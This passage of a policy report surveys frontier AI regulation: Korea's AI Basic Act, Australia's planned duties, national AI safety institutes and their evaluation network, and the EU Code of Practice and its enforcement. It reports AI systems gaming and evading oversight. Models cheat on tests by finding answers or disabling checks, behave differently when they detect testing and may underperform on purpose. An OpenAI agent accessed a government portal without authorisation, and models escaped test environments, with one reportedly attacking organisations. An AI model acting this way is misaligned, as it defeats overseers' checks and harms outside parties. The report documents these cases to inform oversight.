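South Korea and Australia had both joined the Seoul Declaration, a separate statement by governments at the summit (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). South Korea legislated first, when its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the summit. The Act took effect in January 2026.

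For systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the Korean act requires operators to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The act contains no equivalent of the companies' promise to hold a model back. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

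The Seoul commitments are at most one of several sources for the Act. The companies that signed them had also agreed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", but the OECD's principles contain the same idea, and Korean legislators had been debating AI bills since 2020. The Act's definition of AI draws on the OECD's wording, and its stricter rules for "high-impact" uses resemble the EU's for high-risk ones. The Act has, however, survived one change of president. Yoon Suk Yeol, who co-chaired the summit's leaders' session, lost office in 2025, and the Act came into force under his opponent and successor, Lee Jae-myung.

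In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In response, the government ordered a rapid review, accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced compulsory duties for frontier developers on 10 November, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. On the facts reported, a similar intrusion in California would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, since nobody died or was injured.

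The six planned duties would require developers to secure their models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, update their practices as standards change, notify the government rapidly of significant incidents, and submit models to independent evaluation. The Seoul companies had promised the first four in some form, and the American state laws already require incident reporting. The sixth duty is more demanding than either precedent. The Seoul signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and California only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. As Mills reports it, the announcement doesn't credit any earlier text. The intrusion explains why the government acted when it did, but the government may have drawn its requirements from the existing commitments and laws.

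Australia's proposed evaluation duty will be unusual if parliament passes it. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the public evaluation bodies in the sample lacked the power to act on their findings. Australia plans a dedicated regulator that can impose penalties, and expects to legislate in early 2027. When it announced the duties, it had not published a bill, set the penalties, or said whether the regulator could delay a release after a bad evaluation.

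## National AI safety institutes and their international network

Most government testing of unreleased AI models is voluntary for the developer. The institutes that do the testing are mainly research bodies. They can warn a company that its model is dangerous, but of the five in the table, only the EU's belongs to an authority that can keep the model off the market.

| Institute | Legal basis | Money and staff | Access to unreleased models | Power to stop a release |
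|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Research body inside a ministry; no statute of its own | £60 million a year planned until 2029/30; over 100 technical staff | By agreement | None |
| CAISI (US) | Part of a Commerce Department agency; no statute of its own | $10 million a year | By agreement | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | The Commission can demand it | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
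| Japan AISI | Part of a public agency for information technology | No comparable figure | No legal right to it | None |
| Singapore AISI | Part of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University | The centre began in 2022 with S$50 million | No legal right to it | None |

### Research bodies without legal powers

The UK founded its institute in November 2023. According to the AI Security Institute, in mid-2026 it was still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and had priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. Its budget is large for a body of this kind but isn't growing. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough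 to "maintain current operations".

British MPs have praised UK AISI's work but criticised its legal position. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Companies that cooperate voluntarily need not provide a model before release, disclose an incident, or act when the institute's assessment of a model is less favourable than their own. The report lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a legal right to access models and of any power to halt a deployment.

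The institute also depends on the goodwill of the US government. In autumn 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute, then reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the British government proposed a clause for a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A British statute would strengthen the institute's position with companies that want to sell in the UK, but it would not settle what those companies should do if Washington told them to withhold their models.

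The American institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press investigation in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), and has been much less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The administration has also recently renamed the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish it in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

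Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, because an institute without a statute has little protection from the government of the day and few other sources of support.

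Japan and Singapore work mainly through guidance, tools and joint research. Japan launched its institute in February 2024 and published guides to evaluation and red-teaming that September. Singapore made an existing university centre its institute the same year, and a foundation set up by its government maintains Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models. Neither country hosts a developer comparable to OpenAI or Google, so a right to inspect unreleased domestic models would matter less there than in the United States.

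Companies may show more to testers who can't fine them, which is an argument for leaving testers without legal powers. Developers do frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. But this arrangement works only while companies want to cooperate. The EU is trying the opposite arrangement, in which the institution that enforces the rules also has a legal right to access models.

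### From the access agreement to the report

A pre-deployment evaluation begins with a contract or memorandum. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. They cover testing before and after release, joint research and information sharing, and they allow testing in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed their first agreements in 2024, under Biden. A Commerce Department spokesperson said those partnerships were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The practice has therefore survived a change of government, although the new government rewrote the agreements to fit its priorities. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no right to delay a launch.

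Good evaluators do much of their work before they receive the model. They decide what to measure, choose the tasks, and agree on the experiments and even the outline of the report. This practice, which researchers call preregistration, makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterwards and saves time when a company offers access only shortly before a launch.

The developer then provides the model, often in more than one version. For example, testers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon use a version without safeguards, because one that refuses every question on the subject reveals little about how much help the model could give. This test shows how bad misuse could be. They also test the version intended for the public to see how easily people can get around the refusals, which shows how likely it is that a user could get that help.

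The testers give their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. In the United States, experts from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through a national security taskforce that CAISI convenes.

The American and British institutes followed roughly this procedure in 2024 with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. To test the safeguards they were given, they used known techniques for getting around refusals, which defeated them in most cases. Anthropic learned the results before it released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their report four weeks later, on 19 November.

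There is clearer evidence that such tests lead to repairs than that they delay releases. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI found them in the version already on sale, though early access had helped its staff understand how the system worked.

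By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so the public now learns little about this work. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Officials may still act on an unpublished report, but outsiders can't compare it with what the company said about the same model.

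### Ten members and three joint tests

The institutes formed their Network in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after governments at the Seoul summit declared they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China, the main country besides the US where companies develop frontier models, is not a member.

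At the founding meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a first joint test. All three had tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They did this more to compare their testing than to grade the model, and found that small differences in method could change the results. This problem needed solving before anyone based a rule on such scores, because a developer whose model gets different scores from two governments can reasonably ask which one to believe.

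Singapore led a second exercise in 2025 to test whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The participants used two open-weight models and ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the models' refusals. A language model graded the answers, and people also checked them. Safeguards varied in strength between languages and between types of harm. The automated grader was also more reliable in some languages than in others, so an institute that relied on it alone could have wrongly judged a model safe.

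A third exercise, also in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The testers drew tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems with testing methods, because techniques for testing agents were still immature. The published accounts of the second and third exercises list representatives from nine members but none from the United States.

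The exercises were useful for showing where evaluations go wrong. None was used to decide whether to release a model, since most of the models were already public and no developer was waiting for a result before a launch.

### The San Diego consensus and its open questions

In December 2025 CAISI hosted a meeting of the Network in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. The Network dropped "safety" from its name there and made the UK its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The coordinator organises the work and leads the drafting, but it can't instruct the other members or require them to use the results.

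The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agreed. Some are basic scientific practice: deciding the purpose of a test beforehand, reporting enough for others to repeat it, checking its quality and stating the uncertainty. The others are matching the test conditions to the question, describing each evaluation separately, writing headline findings that non-specialists can understand, and considering other languages and cultures. A government could accept all eight without taking a position on how dangerous AI is.

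The disagreements were closer to policy. The participants left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm
- what to test first when time and money are short
- which findings and methods to publish, and which to keep private because they could help someone misuse a model
- how far reports should follow a fixed template
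- how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and filters, and not just the model inside it

The first question matters most for release rules. A regulator can't judge how dangerous a model is from its biology exam score alone. Someone has to argue that a model with that score would help an attacker overcome an obstacle that stops attackers now. Some evaluators make that argument explicitly. Others at the meeting noted that many useful evaluations, such as runs of public benchmarks, don't measure risk.

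Three members published answers to three of the questions in July 2026, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute explained how to build realistic tests of whole systems. Canada's argued for being as open as possible while withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. France's advised evaluators with few resources to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. The other members have not necessarily adopted these papers.

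### What the July 2026 guidance tells evaluators to do

The same month, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*. It is for third-party evaluators (organisations other than the developer) that use existing tests a computer can grade, the simplest being multiple-choice exams. A second language model often grades open-ended answers.

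An evaluator first writes down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure. A benchmark can measure whether a model answers graduate-level science questions correctly, but "scientific ability" is too vague. The evaluator then looks for a suitable benchmark and inspects its questions, because they may be so easy that the best models all score about the same, or the developer may have trained the model on the answers.

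The next stage is capability elicitation, in which the evaluator adjusts the prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluator wants to measure. A model might do badly because it misinterpreted the instructions or had too little time to reason. The evaluator also risks tuning the settings to suit one particular set of questions, so the Network recommends dividing the questions into three groups: two to five questions for initial experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% left untouched until the final run.

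With 500 questions, an evaluator might use 5 to experiment and 370 to tune, and report the score on the remaining 125. If the model gets about half of those 125 right, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way, compared with about four if all 500 had counted, so a small lead over another model would mean little. The Network calls this way of dividing the questions a rule of thumb and accepts a smaller tuning share for very large benchmarks.

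Evaluators should score every model the same way, but they may have to prompt each one differently to find its best performance. Two competent evaluators can therefore get different scores from the same model, so they should keep complete logs, including the model version, the company that served it, the settings and the exact code.

Evaluators start with small runs and read the transcripts for errors that an average score would hide. Models sometimes cheat, for example by searching for the answers online or disabling the check they are supposed to pass. They may also behave differently when they detect a test. Evaluators should report any signs of this, but a model that never mentions being tested may still have detected the test, and there is no settled way to measure that.

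This is sound advice, and a new testing firm could use much of it. But the Network left out most of the tests that matter for a dangerous model. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, expert judgements, a model's tendency to behave badly, or studies of whether a model makes people more capable of causing harm. It also excludes the interpretation of results. An evaluator could therefore follow all of it and still have no basis for telling a developer to delay release. The Network says it may address these areas later, and it has chosen agents as its next priority.

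### Two readings of the new name

The guidance's narrow scope supports the view that the name change was a retreat from safety. The British announcement presented evaluation as a way to build trust and so increase AI adoption. The American account is further from the Network's original purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the aims of taking part are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

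Alternatively, members may have dropped "safety" from the Network's name, and some subjects from its work, to keep the United States in. If it had left, the Network would have lost the government closest to most of the leading developers. The Trump administration had declined to endorse the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 and removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, now CAISI, that June. CAISI then hosted the San Diego meeting. According to NIST, the resulting consensus reflected many of its own efforts. The United States was still listed as a member in July 2026.

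No member has said publicly that it changed the name for this reason. The official explanation is that priorities had evolved and the technology was moving quickly. The change may also have been made partly because the British and American institutes, the network's two best-known members, had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so the old title no longer described them.

The second reading fits the evidence better, mainly because the members kept testing for dangerous capabilities. UK AISI still studies cyber misuse, safeguards and loss of control, and CAISI signed its widest set of testing agreements five months after the San Diego meeting. But the ten governments became willing to describe less of this work together. That is still a loss for countries without their own experts, which can use the joint guidance to run a benchmark but get little help with the tests on which a decision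 to release a frontier model would depend.

### Where the route to national rules stops

The Network borrowed most clearly from an American national institute, CAISI, which published draft guidance on automated benchmarks (NIST AI 800-2) in early 2026. The Network's document explicitly builds on this draft and refers readers to it for details at almost every stage. Other members also contributed. The advice on elicitation draws on British work, and Singapore's government supplied material on testing applications. Ten governments have endorsed much of the American draft's method, which may help it outlast the administration that issued it, but no developer has to follow it.

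The EU Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The Network's guidance is similar, but the Code's requirement could not have come from it. The Commission published the final Code in July 2025, a year before the Network finished its guidance, which cites the Code in a footnote. The AI Office, a member of the Network, could still use the guidance as evidence of which evaluation methods meet the AI Act's requirement to be up to date, but there is no clear sign yet that it has done so.

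Developers' accounts of their testing describe work with individual institutes. OpenAI's Hiroshima report, for example, names the American and British institutes, which got access through agreements with the company rather than through the Network. The report appeared more than a year before the joint guidance.

If a large developer in California promised in its safety framework to follow the Network's guidance, the state could also enforce that promise. But the guidance leaves out safeguards and agents, so the developer could keep its promise without testing for the risks that concern the state most.

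Software may spread the institutes' methods more widely than documents do. UK AISI offers Inspect, a program for running evaluations and recording their results, for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States. The Network recommends both Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. An evaluator who adopts either tool also adopts many of its conventions for logging and scoring, without any government having to pass a rule. Those conventions could well survive a change of government, because replacing working software is inconvenient. A common tool standardises how people run tests, but someone still has to decide what score means a model is too dangerous.

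### The International AI Safety Report

Separately from their work on testing methods, governments have tried to agree on the evidence about AI risks. At the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also sits on UK AISI's advisory board, chairs the report, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

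About 100 experts contribute to each edition. A panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. This process is slow, but it makes disputing the findings later awkward for a government. Bengio's team can work faster and write more bluntly, but the governments involved are less committed to the result. The United States took part in the first edition but declined to back the second, which was still published with the support of China, the EU and the UK.

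The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks. It makes no policy recommendations, so legislators can use it as evidence that a problem exists but can't copy duties from it as they copied the OECD's definition of an AI system. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by scientists from several countries including China and the United States, took the report as a starting point. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which helped to shape SB 53, also started from it in part and cites it repeatedly.

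California's SB 53 is the closest any of the institutes' shared work has come to shaping a binding release rule, but the connection is loose. The California experts used the international report to describe the risks, while the law's duties came mainly from the experts' own recommendations and from company practice.

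## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

European legislators planned the link between a negotiated text and a binding law. The AI Act gives developers of the most capable models a few broad duties, and the EU Code of Practice explains in detail how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about 1,000 participants. A developer that signs its safety chapter also agrees not to release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, a commitment that California and New York left out of their laws.

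### The legal basis for a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Act was still under negotiation, and legislators added such rules to the final text. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and ensure cybersecurity, as the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), explains.

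The Act does not specify which tests a developer should run or how much risk is too much. According to Soder and Prović's *From Code to Compliance* (2025), detailed rules would have been obsolete before they applied, while vague ones would have left companies guessing. Article 56 therefore requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 56*). The idea apparently came from France, Germany and Italy, which proposed compulsory self-regulation for general-purpose models in November 2023. All three belong to the G7, which had issued its Hiroshima Code weeks earlier.

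The Act's wording is better evidence of G7 influence than the duty to take international approaches into account, which is easy to satisfy. Recital 110 lists several systemic risks that "international approaches" have identified, including models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The Hiroshima Code uses almost the same words. The White House pledges that the G7 drew on did not mention models training other models, so the G7 text is the more likely source.

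*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and describes the AI Act itself as inspired by the Hiroshima Code. This is plausible for the parts on general-purpose models, but it can't be true of most of the Act, which the Commission proposed two years before the G7 wrote its code.

### Thirteen drafters and four rounds of comments

The AI Office ran the process. It invited participants in July 2024, received 427 responses to an opening consultation, and chose 13 unpaid experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it. Most of the chairs were computer scientists or researchers in AI governance, and a majority worked at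 institutions outside the EU.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting in September 2024. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) puts the final number of stakeholders at more than 1,400. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and collected written comments and held meetings after each. The third draft contained two commitments for all providers and 16 for those whose models posed systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final version, published on 10 July 2025, reduced the systemic-risk commitments to ten. It came out more than two months after the deadline in the Act, but three weeks before the duties began to apply.

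Nobody voted on the text and the chairs did not need a consensus, so they could keep rules that many participants disliked. But the Code would have had little effect if developers had refused to sign it or if the Commission and member states had found it inadequate. In practice these groups could block the text, while academics and civil society groups could only comment on it. National governments contributed little to the drafting because the AI Board, which represents them, was just getting started.

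The process meets several NETmundial guidelines, such as circulating drafts, but not the one on involving all relevant parties in the decision. It is also hard to check who obtained which changes. The chairs signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from revealing drafting details until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

### From the safety framework to the incident report

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter contains detailed release rules, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. The table lists that chapter's main steps in order.

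| Step | What a signatory does | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Adopts a safety framework at least two weeks before release and gives it to the AI Office unredacted | Match: publish a framework | Partial match: Action 5, publish risk policies |
| Risks | Examines four named risks and looks for others | Partial match: the company chooses which severe risks to cover | Partial match: Action 1 lists weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models |
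| Testing | Evaluates the model and usually brings in independent outsiders | Partial match: outside evaluation "as appropriate" | Match: Action 1, internal and independent external testing |
| Decision | Goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Match: do not deploy if risks stay above the thresholds | Partial match: a general sentence on "substantial risks" |
| Security | Protects unreleased model weights | Match | Match: Action 6 |
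| Release | Sends the AI Office a full report on the model | Partial match: report capabilities and limitations publicly | Partial match: Action 3, a public transparency report |
| Monitoring | Watches for new risks and gives outside evaluators free access | Partial match: assess risks across the lifecycle | Match: Action 2 |
| Incidents | Reports serious incidents within two to 15 days | No match | Partial match: Action 4, share information, without deadlines |

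The first step addresses the vague risk limits that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' voluntary frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must divide each of the four named risks into measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory's framework also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far.

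The four named risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. The drafters state that they chose these risks "taking into account international approaches". Signatories looking for further risks must also consider information from the Network of national institutes, but only if the AI Office has endorsed the Network for this purpose. The institutes' joint work could therefore influence European practice.

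Before releasing a model, the signatory estimates how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. Its testers should be as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model, and should check whether the model is underperforming on purpose. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also take part unless the new model is no more dangerous than one the signatory has already assessed, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the signatory must treat the lack of independent evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

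Suppose tests show that a new model can plan and carry out attacks on well-defended company networks, and the developer's framework accepts this ability only with strong safeguards. The developer adds filters, but testers get around them. Under the Code, the developer cannot release the model yet. It must improve the safeguards or restrict access, then repeat the whole assessment, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests.

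As under the Seoul commitments, the company sets the limit and judges whether its model is below that limit. But a signatory to the Code must justify both judgements to a regulator that can examine the model itself and impose fines.

Signatories send the AI Office the full report by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. The full report gives the company's reasons for releasing the model and the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. California, by contrast, requires a transparency report for every new frontier model.

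After release, developers must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not punish evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. They update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed.

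A company must file its first incident report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. The first three deadlines are shorter than California's ordinary deadline. Signatories must also reassess their frameworks after near misses that suggest their models' risks are unacceptable.

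The Code suggests initially withholding the weights as one safeguard for open-weight models. Its security duties end once a developer publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one already free to download.

Soder and Prović conclude that the Code mostly gives legal weight to existing norms and adds timelines, templates and enforcement. This fits the table, where every step except one has at least a partial match in both earlier texts. The drafters also state that they took international approaches into account, which makes influence more likely than the resemblance alone would suggest.

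### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. A later Commission list has 21 names, but it still includes all the large developers that signed at the start. Many of the other signatories are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the total is a poor measure of how many companies the safety chapter affects.

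Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected to other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation, particularly the copyright provisions. The AI Act still applies to both companies. Meta must still evaluate any model with systemic risk, and because it didn't sign the Code, it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

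Nine of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, including xAI, have accepted the safety chapter, but none of the Chinese companies has. Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the Code it agreed to adopt one for any model with systemic risk and to show it to a regulator. Legal duties and the prospect of fines seem to have influenced Mistral more than the summit did, although the Code would let it keep most of that framework private.

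### Complaints from both sides

Campaign groups objected to the drafting process while it was still under way. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI" (Euronews, 2025). In June, the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

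Providers had better access to the chairs than most other participants. They attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most others met them in large plenary sessions where only a few people could speak. Article 56 of the Act partly justifies this, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to participate and says that civil society and academics "may support the process". Providers also have to carry out the duties, and they know the most about their models. Other groups could ask the chairs for separate meetings, but small charities have fewer staff to send than large providers such as Google.

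It is harder to say how much this access changed the text. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts included whistleblower protections, while the final version mainly refers to an existing EU directive that probably wouldn't cover employees in the United States. Civil society groups also complained that the drafters had downgraded risks to fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Signatories must still consider these rights when looking for further risks, but they are not one of the four named risks. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He concluded that they had no excuse for not following the final code.

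Companies thought the drafters had gone too far. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

Martin Ebers made the legal version of this argument in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He wrote that a code should explain the Act's duties, but that the third draft created new ones. His main example was the requirement for external evaluators, which Article 55 does not mention. He also objected that almost no procedural rules governed the drafting, and argued that the Commission has no power to add to a law when implementing it.

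The requirement for outside evaluators has some basis in the Act. Recital 114 mentions "independent external testing", though only "as appropriate". The final Code kept the requirement with exceptions, roughly halfway between what Ebers and the campaign groups wanted. Providers may comply with the Act without following the Code, but Ebers argues that departing from it will be risky even for companies that never signed, because it will shape how the Commission interprets the Act's duties. He is probably right about this, and that risk is why a voluntary code can change what companies do.

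### What a signature changes

A signatory can point to the Code when the Commission asks how it complies with the Act, but following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the Code's objectives as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and intends to focus on whether they keep their commitments. It may also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

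The AI Office and the AI Board assessed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025, which allowed providers to use it to demonstrate compliance. Companies may sign at any time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information.

The Commission can go further by giving a code "general validity" across the EU through a formal act, after which a company would probably have to follow the code whether or not it had signed. If developers had failed to produce an adequate code, the Commission could have written common rules itself, which gave companies a good reason to take part.

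### Waiting for a technical standard

The Act treats the Code as a temporary measure. European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to write harmonised standards, which are technical standards the Commission requests to support an EU law. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, so the Commission would have to show that the company fell short. This is firmer protection than the Code gives.

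Standards for general-purpose models have been slow to develop. In April 2025 Ebers described European and international work on them as early and mostly informal. Months after the Code came out, the Commission had still not asked for a European standard. Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* projected that standards would arrive three years or more after the Act entered into force, which means August 2027 at the earliest. The Code may therefore last much longer than the word "temporary" suggests.

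International standards could still influence the eventual European ones, and the Code's drafters let signatories rely on international standards that cover the same topics. Much of the Code's content may also be included in the European standard, since developers will have built their procedures around it by then.

Until then, someone has to keep the Code current. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also worried about how many models the rules would cover. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but Soder and Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models already exceeded the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and the chairs expected hundreds within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or finds a better test, the AI Office could spend much of its time on models that are no longer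 near the frontier.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission used the new powers within weeks. It asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published in August. The Commission did not name the developers. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*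 (2026).

Two incidents from the summer became the first real test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By October the Commission had sent both companies requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

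In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations may follow in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies.

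The case may depend on whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October lawyers disputed the Act's reach for this reason. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally describes a planned trial, and it is unclear whether it includes a test that reached real companies by accident.

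OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, whose drafters meant it to cover development as well as release. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out of the company's systems. But signing can't give the Commission powers it doesn't have under the Act. If the exemption applies, the Commission may be unable to enforce the promises most relevant to these incidents.

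### The advisory bodies

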